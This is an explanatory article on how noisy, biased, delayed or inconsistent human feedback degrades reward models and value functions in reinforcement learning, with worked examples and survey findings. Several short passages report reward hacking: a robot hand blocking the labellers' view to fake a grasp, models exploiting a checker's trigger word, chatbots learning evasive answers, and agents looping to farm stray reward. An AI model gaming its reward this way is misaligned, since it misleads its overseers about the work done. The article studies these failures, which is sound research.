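# Why learned value functions can degrade under noisy human reward signals

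## Value functions and the ways human feedback reaches them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, uses a numerical reward to learn how to make a sequence of decisions. Most agents learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come, and favour the actions it rates highly. In a video game, the rules supply the reward. For tasks that nobody can score by formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot or a helpful answer from a chatbot, researchers base the reward on people's praise and scolding, their ratings, or their choices between two examples of behaviour.

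Human judgements are noisier than a game score, and training on them is often less stable. An agent may improve for a while and then get worse, even though the task hasn't changed. This can happen because the agent's estimate of future reward is wrong, or because the estimate is right but the reward is a poor measure of what people wanted. A very small example can introduce most of the terms needed to distinguish these two problems.

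### A corridor of five cells

An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with the goal in cell 5. Its state, s, is the cell it occupies. In each state it can step left or right, but if it steps left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays there. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is a single run at the task. Every other step gives a reward of 0. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

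The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always steps right has a return of 1 from cell 4, 0.9 from cell 3, 0.81 from cell 2 and 0.729 from cell 1. Those four numbers are the state-value function V for that policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A step left from cell 3 lands the agent in cell 2, so Q(3, left) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, compared with 0.9 for a step right.

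The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. It depends heavily on that behaviour. For the agent that always steps right, stepping right in cell 3 has an advantage of exactly 0, because that is its usual behaviour. For an agent that tosses a coin at every step, V(3) is about 0.47 and Q(3, right) is about 0.64, so the same step has an advantage of about 0.17.

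Values of neighbouring states constrain each other, and the Bellman equation states how:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ], where V(s′) = Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state it leads to, E stands for the average over chance outcomes, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. For the best possible policy, the sum gives way to the largest Q in the next state. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, turns that version of the equation into a rule for correcting a guess:

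Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α = 0.5 and, early in training, the agent's table holds 0.2 for a step right from cell 3 and 0.8 for a step right from cell 4, the highest value for that cell. The agent steps from 3 to 4 and receives 0. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.52 above the old estimate, so the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.46. The correct value is 0.9, so the update moved the estimate closer to it. The quantity in square brackets, 0.52 here, is the temporal-difference error, or TD error.

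The target in this update is partly a guess, because it includes the estimate of 0.8 for cell 4, which is also too low. Updating an estimate towards a target that includes another estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets information about the goal reach earlier cells without the agent having to finish an episode each time, but it also spreads errors. If the table had held a mistaken 1.5 for cell 4, the target for cell 3 would have been 1.35, more than any agent can earn in this corridor.

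### From a table to a network

A table with eight entries can store the values for the corridor, but an Atari screen has far too many possible states for a table. Practical systems therefore use a function approximator, usually a neural network, which computes a value from the features of the state. This lets the agent generalise to states it has never met, but an update for one state also shifts the values of others.

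A replay buffer and a target network help stabilize the training of such networks. The replay buffer stores past steps (state, action, reward, next state) and trains the network on random samples of them, so each step can be used many times. The target network is a second copy of the value network with older weights. It supplies the γ max Q(s′, a′) part of the target, which stays fixed for a while as the main network changes. DQN, the deep Q-network that made Q-learning work on Atari games, uses both. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that algorithms that reuse old experience need less data, while those that train only on fresh experience are usually more stable. Human feedback complicates reuse because, if the source of the reward changes during training, stored rewards go out of date unless the program recomputes them.

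Other algorithms use a separate policy with adjustable parameters, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic. After each step, the algorithm uses the critic to compute the TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the critic is accurate, the TD error equals, on average, the advantage of the action just taken. The algorithm then adjusts the actor to make that action more likely if the TD error is positive and less likely if it is negative. Inaccuracies in the critic therefore affect the policy through every update, even though the critic doesn't choose actions.

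### Four routes for human feedback

The simplest way to use human feedback is to replace r with the trainer's signal, or to add the signal to r. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe two early systems that did this. Thomaz and Breazeal's Q-learning agent, which worked in a virtual kitchen, added the trainer's signal to the environment's reward. Cobot, a program by Isbell and colleagues, learned from the users of a text-based online world. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so the agent still learns a full value function, but that function now adds up future praise. If a trainer gives +1 for the step from cell 3 to cell 4, the target in the example above becomes 1.72 and the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.96.

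A value function estimates a sum of future rewards, so one learned from human feedback is meaningful only to the extent that praise behaves like reward. In a user study, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people also gave reward in advance, to steer the next action. Designers have mostly responded, knowingly or not, by discounting future reward more heavily. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, collected the discount factors used in earlier work with human trainers and found values from 0.7 to 0.99, whereas values below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward. Even the 0.99 was a heavy discount, because each step lasted 5 milliseconds and a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its weight.

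TAMER, the framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, takes this to its limit. An attentive trainer, they argued, has already considered the long-term effects of an action before praising it, so there is no need to add up future praise. A TAMER agent fits a model Ĥ(s, a) to the trainer's signals by ordinary regression and picks the action with the highest prediction, one step ahead. *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019) puts the two training objectives next to each other, and the contrast is plain even without the weighting for delayed signals:

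value learning: [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

TAMER: [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]²

where h is the trainer's signal. No estimate from the next state enters the second line. In the corridor, a trainer who gives +1 for every step right and −1 for every step left teaches the model a flat 1 for stepping right in all four cells, where the true Q for the goal reward climbs from 0.73 to 1. Both lead the agent to the goal. Only one of them encodes how far away it is.

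Whether Ĥ counts as a value function depends partly on interpretation. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, classify TAMER's signal as value-like, assuming that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind and roughly reports its Q-values. Knox and Stone, in their 2014 article, treat Ĥ as a reward model that is also an action-value function because γ is 0. This is formally correct, since with γ = 0 the return is just the next reward. But a one-step forecast involves no bootstrapping, the source of many problems specific to value functions. A later variant, VI-TAMER, contains a value function in the strict sense. It uses the same fitted model as its reward, sets γ close to 1 and computes long-run values. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the original TAMER as the special case in which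 γ is 0.

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, dispenses with the value function altogether. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, started from the idea that praise resembles the advantage: people tend to praise improvement on what the agent usually does, and to stop once the improvement is routine. The 0.17 that shrank to 0 in cell 3 follows that pattern. If a person already supplies something like the advantage, no critic has to estimate it, and the actor's parameters θ can change directly with the feedback f:

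θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term gives the direction that makes the action more likely. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm uses the critic's estimate in place of the trainer's feedback, f. The deep-learning version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) restricts f to −1, 0 or 1, so the trainer controls little beyond the direction of the change. It also matches each signal to the action one step earlier, a delay of just over a second, to allow for human reaction time.

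Treating feedback as advantage assumes that trainers intend it that way. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether feedback expresses a reward, a preferred policy or an advantage. Their episodic variant provably converges for all three.

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

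The route that now matters most for language models asks people for comparisons. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, assigned a reward r̂ to every step, and the researchers fitted it so that its totals predicted the choices. The link between totals and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

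P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. If the sums are equal, the model gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A clip whose sum is higher by 1 gets a probability of 0.73, and one whose sum is higher by 2 gets 0.88. Fitting means adjusting the network to minimise −log P for the choices people made. If clip 1's sum is higher by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 when they choose clip 2. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons.

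The agent is then trained on the predicted rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents this way using A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and kept collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model as the agents learned. The agents never received the game's own score, which the experimenters kept for evaluation.

As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only differences in score affect the probability, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged. Likewise, if the clips are equally long, adding 0.3 to the reward for every step doesn't change how well the reward model fits the comparisons. But it can change the best policy. In the corridor, an agent that wanders for ever would collect 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.0, whereas one that walks from cell 1 to the goal would collect about 1.76 before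 the episode ends. Even in cell 4, one step from the goal, finishing is worth only 1.3. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero, which sets the constant by convention because the comparisons don't determine it.

Reward models and value functions are easy to confuse because both are often language models or image networks that output a single number. When the policy is a language model, the reward model usually scores a finished answer, and its training labels don't change after people give them. The value function estimates how much reward remains at each token (a word or piece of a word), and its training targets change whenever the policy does. PPO, the algorithm behind much early training of chatbots, learns a value function alongside the policy. GRPO, a newer alternative, has no value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and judges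 each by its reward relative to the group's average. Preference learning therefore includes a value function in the strict sense only when the algorithm used after the reward model learns one.

COACH, TAMER and GRPO do not use a bootstrapped value function, so if an agent or model trained with one of them gets worse, the places to look are the feedback, the reward model and the policy update.

### Two gaps

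Knox and Stone drew a related line in 2014 when they separated two levels of performance: how well an agent maximises its learning objective, and how well the result serves the task the trainer had in mind. An agent can succeed at one and fail at the other. Where a value function is involved, a further split is useful, because an agent can also be mistaken about how well it will do on its own learning objective. That makes three quantities:

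- the predicted return, which is what the value function forecasts;
- the return actually earned under the learned reward, which anyone can compute by running the policy and adding up discounted rewards;
- the true score, the measure of success the experimenter cares about.

Value error is the difference between the predicted return and the earned return, while reward error is the difference between the earned return and the true score. When the person's signal serves directly as reward, it replaces the learned reward.

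The true score alone cannot distinguish an agent with a faulty value function from one with a faulty reward model. Suppose an episode in the corridor scores 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it never does. Two agents can then both score 0 for different reasons. One has the correct reward but a spurious value estimate of 3.0 for pushing against the wall in cell 1, so it stays there. The other has accurate values for the reward model with the stray 0.3 per step, and it avoids the goal because doing so earns more reward under that model.

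| Agent starting in cell 1 | Predicted return | Return earned under the learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values, correct reward | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Value error | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward error | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

More experience can correct the false estimate of the agent at the wall. If the values are stored in a table and α = 0.5, each push lowers the estimate by 5%, and after 28 pushes it falls below 0.73, the value of walking to the goal. In a network, updates for other states may raise it again. For the agent with the faulty reward model, however, further training on the same rewards only reinforces the behaviour.

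In the narrow sense, a value function degrades when its value error grows during training. People also use the term more loosely when the forecasts stay accurate but the reward error grows, making the values a worse guide to the task. Performance collapse is defined only by the true score, as a lasting fall after the agent had reached a higher level. The term therefore excludes agents that failed because they never learned to reach the goal.

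The size of either gap does not directly determine how well the agent behaves. Adding 5 to every entry of a Q table creates a large value error but changes none of the agent's choices, which depend only on how the actions rank. Conversely, the coin-tossing agent follows a poor policy, with a value of about 0.27 in cell 1, and a critic that predicts 0.27 there is accurate.

Predicted and earned returns can be compared by subtraction only if they share the same policy, starting states and discount factor. Q-learning, for example, predicts the return of the greedy policy, so an agent that still explores at random will earn less than predicted even if the prediction is correct. Subtracting the true score from the earned return rarely gives the reward error, because a reward model's scale is arbitrary and a game score is usually undiscounted. Reward error shows up instead as the earned return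 rising over time while the true score stalls or falls. In an Atari experiment, the experimenter can check for this with the hidden game score, but a chatbot has no such score, so the experimenter has to ask people again.

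## Random error, bias and inconsistency in human feedback

People who train agents get tired, react late, press the wrong key and disagree with one another. More data cancels out only part of the resulting error, though engineers often call all of it noise and expect it to cancel. The remaining error changes the reward itself, so a value function that learns the changed reward accurately will still mislead the agent.

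### Definitions and hard cases

Let h be the feedback on some behaviour x, which may be a single step or a whole clip, and let r(x) be the reward that the designers intended. Then

h = r(x) + b(x) + u

The bias b(x) is the gap between the intended reward and the average feedback on x, taken over all the people and occasions that could have supplied a judgement. The remainder u averages zero for each x by construction, and it counts as random error if it also has the same distribution for every x. Inconsistency means that h varies for the same x, either between people or between one person's judgements at different times.

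Random error always produces inconsistency, but bias can be perfectly consistent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The labellers saw only flat images of the scene, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. More labellers with the same view would have made the same mistake. Researchers can measure inconsistency by asking the same question twice, but to measure bias they need to know the intended reward, which is usually what the feedback was meant to supply.

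Suppose a trainer in the five-cell corridor means to give +1 for every step right and −1 for every step left, but gets tired in the second hour and makes 20% of the key presses at random. These random errors also bias the feedback, because a mistake can only lower the feedback for a step right and raise it for a step left. The average falls from 1 to 0.8 for a step right and rises from −1 to −0.8 for a step left, though a step right still gets the higher average. The feedback is also inconsistent between the first hour and the second. If the agent reaches the far end of the corridor only in the second hour, the weaker praise is given mainly in the cells near the goal, so the bias depends on the state.

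Real trainers drift in this way. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined the continuous scores that 50 people gave agents in three visual games. Individual trainers' scores for similar stretches of play varied widely, especially in the two games that demanded more exploration. Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting expectations, and list fatigue and lapses of attention as further sources of error. In their method, they assume that a trainer's standard stays constant for only about five seconds.

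Two labellers can each be consistent while applying different standards. Suppose one gives +1 whenever the agent reaches the goal, while the other gives +1 only if it wasted no steps. In the pooled data, a roundabout route to the goal earns +1 half the time. If episodes are assigned to labellers at random, this variation behaves much like random error around the average of the two standards. But if one person labels every episode that starts in cell 1 and the other labels every episode that starts in cell 3, the difference in their standards looks like a difference between the states. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for variation that obscures a true label, such as that caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, and treats disagreement rooted in personal beliefs as signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that a model can learn systematic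 differences between labellers but has nothing to learn from accidental errors.

A trainer can judge every action correctly and still press the key late. The effect of the delay depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose every signal arrives one step late. If the agent always steps right, the delay does no harm. If it chooses each step by tossing a coin, the feedback is unrelated to the action it has just taken. If it shuttles between cells 2 and 3, the delay reverses the signal, so every step left earns +1 and every step right earns −1.

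Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, simulated trainers whose signals arrived on time 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. For the shuttling agent, that mixture gives each step to the right an average signal of 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.2, which still has the wrong sign. Arakawa and colleagues found that feedback could harm learning when the algorithm treated it as immediate. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, instead spread each signal over whatever the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

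Actual delays also vary with the situation. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied experts who take control of an agent when it goes wrong. Some reacted late, and some let a small error grow to see whether the agent would recover. The researchers expect delays to lengthen as the policy improves and people come to trust it. They studied imitation learning, where the agent copies the expert, but delays in reward feedback likewise cause errors that depend on the state and the stage of training.

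### The averaging argument

The case for ignoring noise rests on four premises. The errors have mean zero, they do not depend on the state, the learner is linear in the reward, and there are enough samples. Let εₜ be the error at step t, and suppose that errors at different steps are independent and have standard deviation σ. For a fixed policy, the expected return under the noisy feedback is

E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ + εₜ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

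because every error term averages zero. The correct value function is therefore the same with or without the noise. Individual returns do scatter around it, with variance

σ² (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ² / (1 − γ²)

in a task that never ends. The standard deviation is σ/√(1 − γ²), which is about 2.3σ at γ = 0.9 and 7.1σ at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0, as in TAMER, it is just σ. An agent that averages whole returns at γ = 0.99 thus needs about 50 times as many of them as an agent that predicts only the next signal, for the same precision. On these premises, noise costs time and leaves the answer alone.

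If a trainer is in a bad mood for an entire session and every signal carries the same error, the errors are no longer independent. They add up directly, and the standard deviation of their discounted sum at γ = 0.99 is σ/(1 − γ) = 100σ.

### Errors that do not average zero

A trainer with two keys cannot make mistakes that average zero. When the right answer is +1, any mistake lowers the feedback, and when it is −1, any mistake raises it. Let e₊ be the rate at which the trainer turns +1 into −1, and e₋ the rate at which the trainer turns −1 into +1. The average feedback is 1 − 2e₊ in the first case and −1 + 2e₋ in the second. One formula covers both:

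E[h | r] = (1 − e₊ − e₋) r + (e₋ − e₊)

With a grudging trainer whose error rates are e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0.1, an intended reward of +1 becomes 0.4 on average, and −1 becomes −0.8. The gap between good and bad shrinks from 2 to 1.2, and the midpoint falls from 0 to −0.2. If the two error rates add up to more than 1, the gap changes sign and the agent learns the opposite of what the trainer wants.

Experiments on language models trained with automatic checkers can test the formula, because experimenters can inject errors at a known rate, which they can't do with people. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such checkers. With rewards of 0 and 1, the same scaling factor applies, and subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, removes the shift. In one of the studies, experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a factor of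 only 0.2. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct, broadly as the averaging argument predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the factor is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

In the long run, the shrinkage alone does no damage, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The shift is more dangerous because it can make the agent avoid the goal, as the stray 0.3 per step did earlier. Suppose a trainer should give +1 only for entering cell 5, but also gives +1 by mistake for 10% of all other steps, so that those steps earn 0.1 each on average. At γ = 0.99, an agent that never enters the goal collects 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, whereas stepping from cell 4 into the goal earns 1. Even a 1% error rate would make avoiding the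 goal forever as good as reaching it. At γ = 0.9, the error rate would have to be 10% to have the same effect, which is one benefit of the heavy discounting common in work with human trainers.

Performance can collapse after a period of success, even when the algorithm is working correctly. Suppose all values start at zero and the Bellman equation for the best policy is applied repeatedly to every cell, using the average feedback. After two rounds, an agent that starts in cell 3 walks to the goal, because a step right is worth 1.09 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4. In the third round, the value of stepping left from cell 4 rises to 0.1 + 0.99 × 1.09 = 1.18, which is more than finishing is worth. The agent now moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, and its true score drops from 1 to 0. If the rounds continue, the values settle at 10, which accurately predicts the feedback the agent will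 collect by doing this.

### Errors that depend on the situation

When errors cluster around a feature of the behaviour, an agent can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Models did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. Across the studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, and that random errors mostly slow learning.

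The errors can also match mistakes the model already tends to make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports experiments in which the wrong labels came from the model's own wrong answers. Performance fell measurably at noise levels of 20 to 30%, and the experiments revealed no threshold below which noise was safe. With every label wrong, accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, was 11.4% lower than with clean labels. Error rates can also change, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes in its model of false acceptances and false rejections.

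When annotators share a weakness, a model can learn to exploit it. According to Casper and colleagues, annotators who must choose text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive or empty answers. A chatbot trained on their choices can learn to be evasive, and averaging over more annotators who share this preference would only make the reward for evasiveness more precise.

### Learners that are not linear in the reward

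For a fixed policy, the value function is a weighted sum of rewards and therefore linear in them, but learning algorithms often respond to rewards nonlinearly. Q-learning takes a maximum over estimates, which favours those that noise has pushed up. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the result sensitive to the pattern of errors within the group.

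If a model gives four wrong answers to one question and each gets a reward of 0, the model learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing if an error changes all four rewards to 1. But if each reward flips independently with probability 0.1, exactly one flips in 29% of such groups. That wrong answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73, the same as a single correct answer would get.

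*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested how different patterns of error affect training on programming problems, where the error-free reward r was the share of unit tests passed. All four patterns it used give the same average reward, p + (1 − 2p)r, for an error rate p. At p = 0.1, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.883 when the errors flipped whole groups, almost the same as the 0.884 it reached without errors. It finished at 0.863 when they flipped each answer's results independently, and at 0.852 when they flipped single test results independently. The last two figures come from only two runs each, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the size of the differences.

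Reward models fitted to comparisons are non-linear in another way. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of a reward difference is estimated only from how consistently people choose. If they pick clip A over clip B 90% of the time, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. If 10% of the labels are then flipped at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the recorded comparisons. The model then underestimates the difference, with a fitted gap of only ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52.

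Random label flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 10% flips, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.78, a gap of 5 becomes 2.14, and no learned gap can exceed 2.20. Suppose a risky action leads to an outcome 1 better than the safe action with probability 0.8, and to an outcome 5 worse with probability 0.2. Its true expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the agent should avoid it. If people compare each outcome with the safe one and the reward model matches the flipped labels, the learned advantage is 0.8 × 0.78 − 0.2 × 2.14 = +0.19, and the agent takes the risk. The policy is wrong even though the reward model ranks every outcome correctly and the labelling errors are independent of the situation. An allowance for random answers, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, can undo the distortion only if it matches the true error rate.

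### Too few samples

More experience doesn't always average out more of the noise. If the learning rate α stays constant, an estimate of the next signal is a moving average whose standard deviation settles at σ√(α / (2 − α)), where σ is the standard deviation of a single signal. At α = 0.5, that is 0.58σ, the same as for an average of three signals, and longer training doesn't reduce it.

A learned reward model is a bigger obstacle because it repeats its errors. Suppose σ = 1 and the model's prediction for a step is effectively an average of 25 human signals. Its error there will typically be about 1/√25 = 0.2, and will stay the same even if the agent visits that step a million times. If the agent can repeat the step forever, the error in its return at γ = 0.99 is 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20. Random error in the labels has become bias in the reward model, and only more labels can reduce it. This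 also limits what the experiments by Plesner and colleagues imply for human feedback. They drew fresh errors each time the model was given a question, so the errors could cancel out in a way that those of a fixed reward model would not.

More labels help when the errors are independent. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), the reliability of a single annotator's grade was 0.571 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is too low by the usual standards. The reliability of a panel's mean grade was 0.802, about what averaging three grades with independent errors would produce. However, reliability measures only consistency, so a panel whose members share a misconception will still score very well.

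### How often annotators agree

Two people who compare the same pair of responses typically agree on the better one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reported 72.1% agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. This corresponds to a kappa of 0.428, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). Agreement also varies with the task. Annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while those in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time.

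Some published figures are much higher because the researchers filtered the data first. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons. They kept the three annotations of each sample that agreed best and dropped the samples on which even those three differed widely. They also recruited specialists and checked their work, so filtering does not account for all of the agreement. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control. Kappa calculated after such filtering is a better measure of consistency in the reward model's training labels than of agreement among the annotators.

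An agreement rate is weak evidence about the type of error. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and each person independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two people then agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so an agreement rate of 71.4% implies that e is about 17%. But the rate would be the same if everyone agreed on 43% of the pairs and effectively chose at random on the rest, or if people split into two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences on the rest. Extra labels would recover the right answer in the first case, but in the last case the disputed pairs have no single right answer.

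Asking the same person again can separate these possibilities. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. Consistency was 73.9% when the first answer was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better". So people can disagree with themselves about as often as with others. But with only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus ten percentage points, and the task involved personalised answers, which may be unusually hard to judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) presents related evidence from two larger datasets, in which annotators gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart, and suggests that some labels may not reflect stable preferences.

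In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets, including samples that the published version of one had left out. They found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. After reading samples of these, they judged that more than 75% of the disagreements had to do with matters such as length, style or an ambiguous request. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other, and a case could have several causes. These labels show that a reasonable person could have chosen either response, but not that each annotator would make the same choice next week, so the finding is compatible with poor consistency over time. Many comparisons probably involve both a real difference in taste and a good deal of wavering by individual annotators.

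Either way, the usual treatment of disagreement adds a distortion. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to individual labels puts the reward gap between them at ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If researchers keep only the majority vote of three labellers, short answers win 64.8% of the time and the gap grows to 0.61, although nobody's opinion has changed. Larger panels widen it further. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every annotation. The agent is then strongly rewarded for matching one group's taste, and its value function treats that reward like any other.

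*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons between two options cannot identify the hidden types in a mixed group of annotators, however much data is collected, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. Pooling different people's preferences can also produce circular ones. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each person is consistent, but no assignment of rewards fits all three majority preferences, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

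### How people choose between clips

The Bradley-Terry formula for clips also assumes that people compare the sums of the rewards within them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and argue that people judge something else. Suppose one clip shows an agent walking from cell 1 to cell 3 of the corridor, and another shows it walking from cell 3 to cell 1. The agent doesn't reach the goal in either clip, so both sums are 0, and the formula predicts that people will choose at random. But anyone who knows where the goal is will surely prefer the first.

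Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best available ones:

regret = Σ [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

The star marks the values of the best policy, and the sum runs over the steps in the clip. A step towards the goal has a regret of 0. With γ = 0.9, the two steps back have regrets of 0.171 and 0.154, so the second clip totals about 0.33 and the model ranks the first clip higher. Knox and colleagues also imagine two cars. One speeds towards a wall in a clip that ends just before the crash, and the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has not yet incurred a penalty.

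To compare the two models, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed as money, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They measured the average penalty −log P on choices held out from the fit. Guessing gives 0.69, partial return gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. Regret described the choices better, but neither model fit them closely. The typical probability assigned to the option people chose was about 54% under partial return and 57% under regret. With small sets of preferences, regret led to near-optimal policies more often. With large sets, both models led to near-optimal policies, after the researchers had added clips chosen to help partial return.

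If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, the fitted reward is the advantage under the best policy. This reward is 0 for every step towards the goal and negative for every step away. The best policy is still the best, but its value is 0 in every cell, so the value function no longer contains information about the distance to the goal.

If people always choose the option with the larger partial return (the sum of its rewards), with no randomness, their choices can be used to infer the order of the rewards but not their size. Knox and colleagues describe a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount, against a safe option worth 0. People who choose this way will rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss whether the win is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is 11.

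The way researchers ask a question also changes the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, kept the underlying reward fixed and varied the information on screen, the participants' training and the wording of the question. Showing people the quantities a preference model uses, or training them to follow that model, brought their choices close to it. Changing the wording alone worked only in some settings, and for one model the training did not carry over to a new task. When the wording shifts a label, the person who gave it has not made a mistake, and asking more people the same question will not reveal the shift. For language models, the choice between the partial return and regret models has mattered less so far, because people usually judge a complete response as a single step, and the two models then largely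 coincide. They differ again in conversations with many turns.

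## Training on labels known to be partly wrong

If wrong labels make an agent worse, cancelling their effect should restore its performance. The clearest test is to train the same agent separately on correct rewards, on deliberately corrupted rewards, and on the same corrupted rewards with a correction applied. If the corrected agent does as well as the one trained on correct rewards, the wrong labels caused the drop in performance. If it does no better than the uncorrected agent, either something else is responsible or the correction assumes the wrong kind of error. Several of the best-known experiments don't report the run on correct rewards, so they can show an improvement but not a full recovery.

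### Reversing known error rates

The grudging trainer described earlier turned 30% of intended +1s into −1 and 10% of intended −1s into +1, so the average feedback for an intended reward r was 0.6r − 0.2. Solving for r gives a corrected reward of (h + 0.2) / 0.6 for each recorded signal h. A recorded +1 now counts as 2, and a recorded −1 as −1.33. The corrected reward averages 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.33 = 1 when the trainer means +1, and 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1.33 = −1 when the trainer means −1.

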